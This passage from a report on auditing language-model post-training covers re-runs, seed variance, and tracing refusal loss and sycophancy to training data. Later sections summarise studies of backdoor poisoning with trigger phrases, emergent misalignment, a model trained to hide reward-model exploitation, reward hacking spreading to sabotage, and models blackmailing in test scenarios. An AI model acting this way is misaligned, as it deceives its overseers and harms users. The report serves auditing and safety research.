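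*From Base to Reasoning Model* gives a more recent example from the AI company Pluralis. Working alone with one eight-GPU machine, Siri took Meta's Llama 3.2 1B through four stages of training in a matter of weeks, using the open recipe and data of Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Preference training keeps a second copy of the model in memory, so Siri had to cut the maximum length of an example from 24,576 tokens to 8,192 and remove longer ones. After this stage, the model followed instructions 61 per cent of the time when answering without written reasoning, compared with 47 per cent for Meta's own post-trained version. Its score on graduate-level science questions, answered with written reasoning, fell from 27 to 21 per cent.

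The whole dataset was public, but the long examples, which taught extended reasoning, had to be removed because the hardware was limited. This stage therefore became a re-run with substitute data. Siri thinks the removal probably shifted the data towards short, compliant answers. The four benchmarks covered mathematics, science and instruction-following, so the effect of the removal on refusals is unknown.

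### The effect of the starting model

The same recipe can have very different effects on different base models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics problems with GRPO, changing only the reward rule. Some of the rules were useless by design. The table shows how each rule affected Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before this training.

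| What earned a reward | Change in MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting something in an answer box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones, but on Llama and OLMo 2 models it did little or lowered scores.

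Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of writing Python code while working out a problem, even though it can't run the code. The model got 60.9 per cent of answers right when it wrote code and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. Training with any of the useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to about 90 per cent or more. The training made an existing habit more common, and that habit happened to be useful in this model.

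Researchers still disagree about why random rewards do this. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping of updates, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama but attributes it to Qwen having seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. A third group found gains on other models too and thinks the model's strength matters most. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews all three explanations and treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. Leaked questions probably explain a good part of the result, since the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. But the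 starting model must matter in other ways too, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that one model changed more than another after training on identical answers with identical random rewards.

An auditor has to start from the same base model as the developer. If the developer hasn't released it, a similar model is a poor substitute. The auditor also needs a control run. Suppose a developer claims that a reward for honesty made its model more honest, and the auditor's re-run also produces a more honest model. The auditor should then repeat the run with random rewards, because the model might have become more honest even without the honesty reward.

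### Re-runs that measured alignment

Few re-runs have measured alignment. Nearly all the projects described so far tested mathematics, science, programming or instruction-following. There are three partial exceptions.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this happens more generally. They didn't have Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training, so they rebuilt the experiment with open models, tasks and software. Their models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. The effect may be weaker than Anthropic found, or it may depend on something in Anthropic's private data or models, and an auditor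 can't tell which from a partial match like this one.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. They released their version with its data so that others could practise finding hidden objectives. The replication is useful for testing auditors' methods, but it doesn't check any developer's claims about its product.

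The largest of the three used the Tülu 3 recipe. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, three trained on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They ran Tülu 3's SFT and DPO stages twice from each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 finished models. They then gave each model 3,212 prompts that disguised harmful requests, sampled 20 answers to each prompt, and measured how often the model failed to refuse.

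The team found that which prompts a model failed on depended mainly on the pretraining run that produced its base model. Per-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same base. The correlation was 0.811 for models whose bases came from different runs on the same pretraining data, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models with different pretraining data. Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed raised the correlation only to 0.844. The gap between models that shared a base and models that did not was almost the same size when the team replaced Tülu 3's safety examples with an equal number from other public datasets.

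So an auditor who re-runs the post-training on a freshly trained copy of the base model should expect the result to have different weak spots from the released model, even with the right data. The results also suggest a new way to test an origin claim. Each model's pattern of failures was enough to identify its base model among all 75 every time, and 50 random prompts were enough 98 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues showed this only for models with the same post-training recipe, so the test may not work when the recipes differ.

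Auditing a partly closed release requires running the developer's recipe with substitutes for its private data and checking whether the resulting model behaves like the released one. None of these three projects did this. Auditors who try it will have to borrow most of their standards from capability research.

### How much scores vary by chance

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what happens when results from re-runs are carefully rechecked. The researchers first measured how much an unchanged model's score varies. They tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, using different random seeds to generate the answers. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points and was largest on the smallest tests, such as AIME. Running the same model on different computer clusters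 changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

They then re-tested published models under fixed conditions, with ten seeds for the small benchmarks. Several gains disappeared. The reported gains for the Open-RS models, made by further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, were 10 to 15 per cent. In the new tests these models averaged between 28.9 and 31.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for the starting model, which had a standard deviation of 4.8. STILL-3 and a 7B version of Light-R1 also showed no significant gain. DeepScaleR did, scoring 37.0 on AIME 2024 and 30.3 on AIME 2025, where the starting model had scored 22.3.

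Reinforcement learning fared better when it began from an ordinary base model, although many of those gains shrank on AIME 2025. Gains from fine-tuning on reasoning examples held up best. The OpenThoughts team's 7B model, for instance, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 for the Qwen model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for any small benchmark.

Those seeds affect only the test, but training has its own randomness, which can change safety scores substantially. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions with no safety content. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested every resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73 per cent of the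 requests under one seed and 82 per cent under another. Still, fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case. An auditor can therefore trust a finding that training lowered refusals much more than an exact rate.

Refusals of harmless requests may vary more between training seeds than refusals of harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three refusal-training recipes on Qwen3-8B. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 points, while the rate of wrongly refusing harmless XSTest prompts differed by up to 8.0 points.

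In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the choice of pretraining data explained about 49 per cent of the variation in overall failure rates, the individual pretraining run 32 per cent and the post-training seed 19 per cent, all with wide margins of error. Based on their other figures, changing only the post-training seed gives a standard deviation of roughly two points. An auditor who has the right base model can use this as a starting guess, though it comes from small models and a seed that changed only the order of the examples.

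Too few test prompts can obscure all of this. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports refusal rates 20 points apart from two training runs of the same configuration, but the test had only ten prompts, so the difference was two answers. With ten prompts, a refusal rate of 50 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 76 per cent. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested this by giving 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models under 20 combinations of seed and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are). Chang and colleagues cite a finding that such changes flip a model's decision on about a quarter of prompts, on average.

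### Judging whether the released model fits

Suppose an auditor runs a recipe five times on substitute data, starting from the developer's base model. The five resulting models refuse 84, 88, 81, 86 and 86 per cent of a set of harmful prompts, and the released model refuses 91 per cent (all figures are invented). The auditor then has to determine whether 91 per cent is too high to have come from the same process.

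It's tempting to compare 91 with the average of the re-runs, but the released model is a single run and will vary like one. The right comparison is with a prediction interval, the range in which one further run would probably fall. If the results follow a bell curve, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where x̄ is the mean of the n re-runs, s is their standard deviation and t comes from a standard table. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the variation of the new run and the 1/n for uncertainty about the mean. Here the mean is 85. The squared differences from it add up to 28, so s is √(28/4), or about 2.65. For five runs and 95 per cent confidence, t is 2.78. The interval is 85 ± 8.0, or about 77 to 93 per cent, so the released model fits.

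With 20 re-runs and the same mean and standard deviation, t falls to 2.09 and the interval narrows to about 79.3 to 90.7 per cent. The released model now falls outside the interval. It matched before only because five runs are too few to rule out much. Two runs would be almost useless. With only the first two scores, 84 and 88, the interval would have been 86 ± 44. Going beyond 20 runs would narrow the interval only slightly, because even an unlimited number would leave it at about 79.8 to 90.2.

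The calculation assumes that the auditor tested every model, including the released one, in the same way, and that the developer released an ordinary run. Developers often train several models and keep the best, as Ai2 did with one stage of Tülu 3. If this developer had trained ten models and released the one that refused most often, the chance of a refusal rate of 91 per cent or more would be about 11 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a single run. Before drawing any conclusion from a mismatch, an auditor should ask how many runs the developer made.

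Testing many behaviours at once makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor computes a 95 per cent interval for each of 20 unrelated measures, an honest developer's model has a 64 per cent chance of falling outside at least one of them. The auditor should choose the important measures in advance or use wider intervals.

When the data is a substitute, even a clear mismatch has several possible explanations. The developer may have misreported the recipe, or its private examples may have taught more refusals than the auditor's did. To narrow this down, the auditor can run the recipe on several different datasets. If the auditor trains one set of models with safety data and another without, and the released model scores well within the range of the second set, the developer's claim to have used a large amount of safety data would look doubtful. Lambert and colleagues saw an 18-point drop without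 Tülu 3's safety examples, which is about seven times the standard deviation in the invented example. Re-runs can detect a difference of that size, but they are unlikely to distinguish between two reasonable safety datasets whose effects differ by a point or two.

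## Tracing behaviour to training data that is public

If a re-run with substitute data produces a less safe model than the released one, an auditor can suspect that the private data explains the difference but can't identify the examples responsible. In 2026, two groups of researchers studied models whose post-training data is public, and their results show roughly how much more an auditor could learn with access to the data.

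### Searching a preference dataset

Dolci is the post-training data for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Its preference set has 259,922 pairs of answers, too many for anyone to read. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict what those pairs would teach a model before training it on them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, led the team. For the search, the team used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Dolci, and it added Olmo models in later tests.

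The search relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into about 65,000 features, with roughly 128 active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. The search has five steps:

1. Group the features that tend to fire together. This produced 814 groups, each of which roughly represents a concept.
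2. Run both answers in every pair through the model and record which groups fire in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred.
3. Use those records to sort the pairs into 512 clusters with similar content.
4. In each cluster, measure whether each concept appears more in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones.
5. Split the data in half, discard any result whose direction differs between the halves, and rank the rest by the smaller of the two effects.

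For step 4, each pair i gets a score for a group R of features:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} (a_{i,g} - b_{i,g})$$

Here a is 1 if feature g fires on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in the preferred answer and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the rejected answer. The result for a cluster is the average score inside it minus the average score across all other pairs. Suppose the refusal features average −0.30 in a cluster about weapons and +0.05 elsewhere (invented figures). The difference is −0.35, so the labels in that cluster favour answers that don't refuse. Without the subtraction, almost every concept would look rewarded if preferred answers were longer throughout the dataset, because more features of every kind fire on longer answers.

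With 814 groups and 512 clusters, there are more than 400,000 combinations to test, and some will look striking by chance. The check in step 5 does little to rule these out, because a combination with no real effect has an even chance of pointing the same way in both halves. Results from after training are better evidence. Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the pairs with DPO, had it answer prompts from Dolci before and after, and measured how much each concept changed. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in those changes.

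In some Dolci pairs, the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one discourages it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore predicted that DPO would weaken the model's refusals. They compared checkpoints from before and after DPO for Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using tests that included HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. All four models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. The 70B model used Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci, so its decline in refusals must have come from other pairs.

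The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, including those in XSTest that only sound dangerous. So preference training seems to have made these models less inclined to refuse in general, which a developer might regard as partly an improvement. An auditor who ran only HarmBench would miss the drop in refusals of harmless requests.

#### Behaviours nobody thought to test

Bhalla and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with a type of prompt and looking for what the preferred answers to it had in common. These clusters of prompts often make up only around 0.1 per cent of the data, and the predictions were less accurate, accounting for 58 per cent of the variation. But the search found some very specific behaviours. After DPO, the model was more likely to go along with users' speculative physics theories, to invent web links when people asked about sensitive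 subjects, and to recognise which benchmark a question came from.

According to Ai2's account of the research, one cluster of prompts asked for fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Ai2 says Olmo became more willing to write these stories, but Bhalla and colleagues tested this on a Llama model trained on Dolci.

No auditor would have written a test for that. With checkpoints alone, auditors can find only the changes they think to measure, but a search of the data can suggest behaviours to test. The search is therefore most useful for checking claims that something is absent, such as a claim that a model has no undisclosed bias. It can still miss a behaviour if the autoencoder has no features for it or if nobody notices the cluster in a long list.

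### Testing a suspected cause by retraining

The search finds associations between examples and behaviours. To find out whether the examples cause a behaviour, a researcher has to change them and retrain the model.

Bhalla and colleagues first did this with habits they planted themselves. They rewrote about 5 per cent of the SFT answers and replaced the answers in about 5 per cent of the preference pairs to encourage a habit such as excessive formality, overconfidence or talking about goblins. The trained models picked up the habits. In the goblin experiment, half of the answers on a general set of tests mentioned goblins. Because the researchers had changed the data themselves, they could be confident that the change caused the habits.

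They had to alter the SFT data as well as the preference pairs. DPO adjusts the probabilities of answers the starting model might already give, so it has trouble teaching something the model almost never does. The alternative was to loosen DPO's limits on how far the model could move from its starting point, but this harmed the model's other abilities. An auditor who finds a strange habit after DPO should look at the SFT data too.

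#### Repairing the loss of refusals

The team then tried to prevent the loss of refusals that DPO had caused. For the Olmo models, they started from Ai2's official SFT checkpoints and ran DPO themselves, with and without each repair. The method that worked best was reward shaping, which adds a term to the DPO formula for the concept that the developer wants to discourage:

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c)-s(y_r)\,] + \lambda\,[\,k(y_c)-k(y_r)\,]\big)$$

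As before, s(y) is the model's shift towards an answer. The correction adds k(y), which measures how strongly an answer shows the concept, and λ, which sets the correction's strength. Suppose the concept is complying with harmful requests. If the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the new term is positive and the pair has less influence on training. If the answers are reversed, the term is negative and the pair has more influence.

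Reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently made the model refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Filtering out the suspect data was less reliable. The team also tried adding an instruction to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction, but this helped so inconsistently that they dropped it from the results.

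Restoring refusals with reward shaping doesn't prove what weakened them. Reward shaping changes the influence of every pair in which the two answers differ on the concept, so it could work whatever the cause. Filtering is a more direct test because it removes only the suspect examples. Ai2 appropriately claims only that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to particular examples.

The fan fiction case shows that a plausible cause can be incomplete. The researchers removed the matching preference pairs and ran DPO again, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They think the SFT data had already taught the model this kind of story and that other pairs rewarding fan fiction strengthened it, but they haven't tested this by removing the SFT examples. Across the four narrow habits, the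 best repair reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

Even a well-chosen change can affect more than its target. When the team tried to stop a model from overusing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, its use of tables, emojis and other formatting usually fell too. An auditor who retrains a model on altered data should measure related behaviours as well as the one under investigation.

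### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers have usually blamed preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them and reward models often score such answers higher. Bhalla and colleagues found little sign of this in their Llama model, which already scored high on sycophancy tests after SFT and whose scores changed only slightly after preference training with DPO.

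Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined the question in more detail. They tested every major checkpoint of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B and Ai2's Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks mathematics and medical questions, then pushes back on the model's answers with objections that range from simple disagreement to an invented academic citation. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
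- The Perez test, named after its lead author, has users describe themselves and their beliefs before asking the model for its opinion. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50 per cent is neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and measures whether the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts questionable assumptions.

The table gives the scores as percentages, where higher means more sycophantic.

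| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
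| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but across all nine the average increase was only about 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

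This is convincing for SmolLM3, whose scores fell or stayed the same after preference training. It is less convincing for Olmo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test and accounts for three of the four increases. The fourth and largest increase was Tülu 3's 7.2 points on the Perez test.

The 92 per cent figure also understates the importance of the later stages on the Perez test, because it measures from zero when a neutral model would score 50. Measured from 50, Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had 68 per cent of the released model's bias towards the user. Most of the remaining increase came in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when Olmo 3's score rose from 81.8 to 93.5.

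The ELEPHANT averages cover only four of the benchmark's seven measures, so they omit some large changes. One omitted measure is how often the model avoided giving direct guidance to people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. During DPO, that rate rose by 18.1 points in Olmo 3 and 15.7 in Tülu 3. If the average had included all seven measures, Tülu 3's score would have risen by 1.5 points instead of falling by 0.8, and preference training would have raised sycophancy in five of the nine comparisons.

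#### What intermediate checkpoints reveal

Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed. It is also good evidence that the stage between them caused the change, because the developer started that stage from the earlier checkpoint. The main uncertainty is chance, since each developer ran each stage with its own seed, and a different seed might have moved the score by a couple of points. Olmo 3's 2.2-point rise on the Perez test during DPO could be due to chance, but its 11.7-point rise in the next stage almost certainly isn't.

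An auditor who is missing a checkpoint can attribute a change in behaviour to the wrong training stage. SFT more than doubled the rate at which SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers, from 24.5 per cent after mid-training (an extra stage between pretraining and SFT) to 53.4 per cent. Hugging Face released the mid-training checkpoint, but the table doesn't include it, so SFT seems there to have reduced the rate from 65.9 per cent.

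In SmolLM3's last step, Hugging Face merged, without further training, the preference-trained model with another version that specialised in long documents, and the SycEval score fell from 48.0 to 42.6 per cent. An auditor who had only the SFT checkpoint and the released model might have credited preference training with the whole improvement.

### Scoring data by a model's internal directions

Checkpoints can't show which examples made a model sycophantic. To look for those examples, Yang and colleagues took 450 questions from the Perez test and gave each model two answers to each question, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't. They recorded the model's internal activity at the answer and averaged the difference between the two answers over all the questions. The average is a direction, v, in the model's internal space that should correspond to sycophancy.

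They checked the direction by adding it to each model's activity while the model answered 20 requests for approval of bad ideas. Another model graded the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but barely changed for Olmo 3, from 27.2 to 28.0. Subtracting the direction from Olmo 3 had a clearer effect, lowering its score to 16.2.

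Each training example x then received the score

$$(\bar{a}(x) - \mu) \cdot v$$

where ā(x) is the model's average activity while reading the example and μ is the average over all the sampled training data. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference examples scored somewhat higher in Olmo 3, and SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3. But the models saw far more SFT examples: about 43 times as many as preference pairs for SmolLM3, 17 times for Olmo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3. In all three families, the four datasets with the highest scores came from SFT. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are exposed to more sycophancy during SFT, while acknowledging that the scores don't prove cause.

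There are good reasons for that caution. The top dataset for Tülu 3 consists of mathematics problems, and a typical one asks what Mr Johnson will spend on taking his three children to the pool. Olmo 3's top dataset is similar and includes a problem about a farmer weighing his cows, and neither example contains flattery. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly be detecting those.

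The rankings can also depend on which checkpoint is used for scoring. For Olmo 3, the base model and the released model ranked the datasets similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. For Tülu 3, the correlation was 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance.

Comparing the amounts of data is also a problem because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. The average score of its examples therefore matters less than whether the preferred answers score higher than the rejected ones. They did in all three families, so if the scores reliably predicted behaviour, preference training should have made all three models more sycophantic. But SmolLM3 became less sycophantic on two tests and didn't change on the third.

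A better test would be to remove the suspect datasets, repeat SFT and measure sycophancy again, as Lambert and colleagues did for safety with Tülu 3. Many university groups could afford to do this for models of this size.

Even tracing sycophancy to the SFT data might not identify its original source. Other companies' models wrote many of the SFT answers, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3, and those models had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy in the SFT data may have come from that training.

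### Findings that needed the data

The next table separates the main findings by what the researchers needed to reach them.

| Finding | Materials needed | Strength of the evidence about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO | Checkpoints from before and after | Strong for the stage, none for particular examples |
| Some Dolci pairs reward unsafe compliance | The pairs and an SFT checkpoint | Moderate: the search predicted a change that then happened |
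| Altering about 5 per cent of the data creates a new habit | The data, the recipe and computing power | Strong, because the researchers made the change |
| Most sycophancy was present after SFT | Checkpoints | Strong for the timing, with exceptions |
| Olmo 3 sided with users more after its last stage | Checkpoints | Strong for the stage, none for particular examples |
| Some SFT datasets score high for sycophancy | The data and a model's internal activity | Weak until someone retrains without them |

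A developer that can't publish its training data could still publish its checkpoints, which would let outsiders test claims about whole stages of training. Publishing them raises no obvious copyright or privacy problems beyond those of releasing the final weights. Few developers do it, possibly because competitors might learn something from the checkpoints.

Public data wouldn't explain everything either. Olmo 3's result on the Perez test rose most in the last training stage. Ai2 released the prompts for that stage but not the answers the model wrote during it, so Yang and colleagues had nothing to score.

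### Larger models with private data

Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger models, since theirs had at most 8 billion parameters. Bhalla and colleagues saw refusals weaken in models of up to 70 billion, and Tülu 3's safety scores also fell after DPO at 405 billion, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent the problem. But all of these models used Ai2's data, and a company that put more refusals into its preference pairs might see the opposite. Preference training had different effects on the three models in the sycophancy study, so an auditor shouldn't assume that its effect on another model will match their average.

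Many recent large models also learn more from reinforcement learning and from specialist teachers than Tülu 3 did. Sycophancy could come from a teacher's answers or a judge's preferences, and neither study examined either source.

The methods should carry over better than the numbers. Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoder on about 750 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards, and the search only requires running the model over the preference pairs. A large developer could do the same with its private data before each DPO run and show an auditor the clusters it found. Anyone who wanted to repeat the published search exactly would have to ask the team which layer of the model the autoencoder was placed at, because the paper's main text gives the 24th and the appendix gives the 20th.

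## Testing the weights when the data is withheld

Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data, so researchers could find the preference pairs in it that reward unsafe answers. If a developer keeps its data private, an auditor can look only for the effects of such examples on the finished model. Those effects can be large even when the examples are few or look harmless, and the config can be the same whether or not the data includes those examples.

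### Small datasets with large effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to claim that AIs should enslave humans and to give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after fine-tuning was about 50 per cent.

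"Emergent Misalignment" reports that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without being asked for it became broadly misaligned. In a control experiment, the answers were the same but the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for educational purposes, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. An auditor who received a developer's example answers without the prompts therefore could not tell which model to worry about.

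In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every response that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's, though someone reading the training data would have found no mention of that animal. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

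Subliminal learning may matter less for finished products than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 10,000 examples per dataset. The effect appeared only when they trained LoRA's small add-ons, and only with add-ons of certain sizes. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, as developers usually do in a large post-training run. But Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

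The system prompt also affected the result. Nief and colleagues trained one student model to prefer wolves while using the default system prompt of Alibaba's Qwen. With that prompt in place, 50.4 per cent of the student's answers mentioned a wolf, compared with 12.9 per cent with no system prompt and 8.9 per cent for the original model. An auditor who removed the default prompt to get a "clean" test would have missed most of the effect.

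#### Poisoned data

An outsider can also tamper with training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

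For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, an auditor with full access to the data would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The models mostly refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase. An ordinary safety test would therefore look normal, and an auditor who tried a phrase close to the trigger would get no hint of it. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so even a three-token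 trigger could be any of about two quadrillion sequences.

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker could tamper with that data to plant a backdoor in the model. A developer could then claim in good faith that its model has no backdoor and be wrong.

#### Data that improves a model

Changes in the data can also make a model behave better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an older Claude model that blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios 22 per cent of the time. The researchers trained it on three million tokens of conversations in which an assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This cut the rate to about 1 per cent, even though the model only advises someone else in the training data and faces the dilemma itself in the test.

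Most of the improvement came from having Claude rewrite each answer in the data before training to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In related runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

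Publishing the data wouldn't settle absence claims either. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Behavioural tests

An auditor who has downloaded a model can ask it any number of questions under any system prompt. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count this kind of outside testing among the advantages of open weights. They argue that a rigorous science of managing these models' risks also needs openness about methods and evaluations.

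Private training data makes good test results harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on scenarios that closely resembled their tests, which improved the models' scores on those tests but not their results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after this kind of training, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. An outsider can't tell whether a developer has done the same, which is another reason to test with fresh prompts.

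Whether a test reveals misalignment can depend as much on the form of the question as on its subject. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code. Some models that had seemed normal in ordinary conversation turned out to be misaligned in this format. Auditors who don't know what the training data looked like have to guess which formats to try. New scenarios also keep exposing new problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

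#### Political refusals in DeepSeek's models

Testing has revealed at least one important alignment choice that a published recipe left out. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues built a program that searches for topics a model won't discuss. It uses prefilling, where the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. They first ran it on Tülu 3 8B, whose public safety data let them check the results. The program found 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts.

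They then tried it on the 70-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. On subjects politically sensitive in China, this model often skipped its usual written reasoning and gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had memorised those answers.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes a late round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. It says R1 scored lower than an earlier DeepSeek model on a Chinese test of factual knowledge because safety training had made it refuse some questions, but it doesn't identify those questions or mention political subjects. An auditor could have confirmed everything in the report about rewards for correct answers without learning which questions the safety training made R1 refuse.

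The tests can't show whether DeepSeek wrote political examples on purpose or at which stage of training they were introduced. This was also a fairly easy case because Chinese rules require AI services to uphold official political values, which gave testers a good idea of what to ask about. A hidden bias toward one drug company would be much harder to detect.

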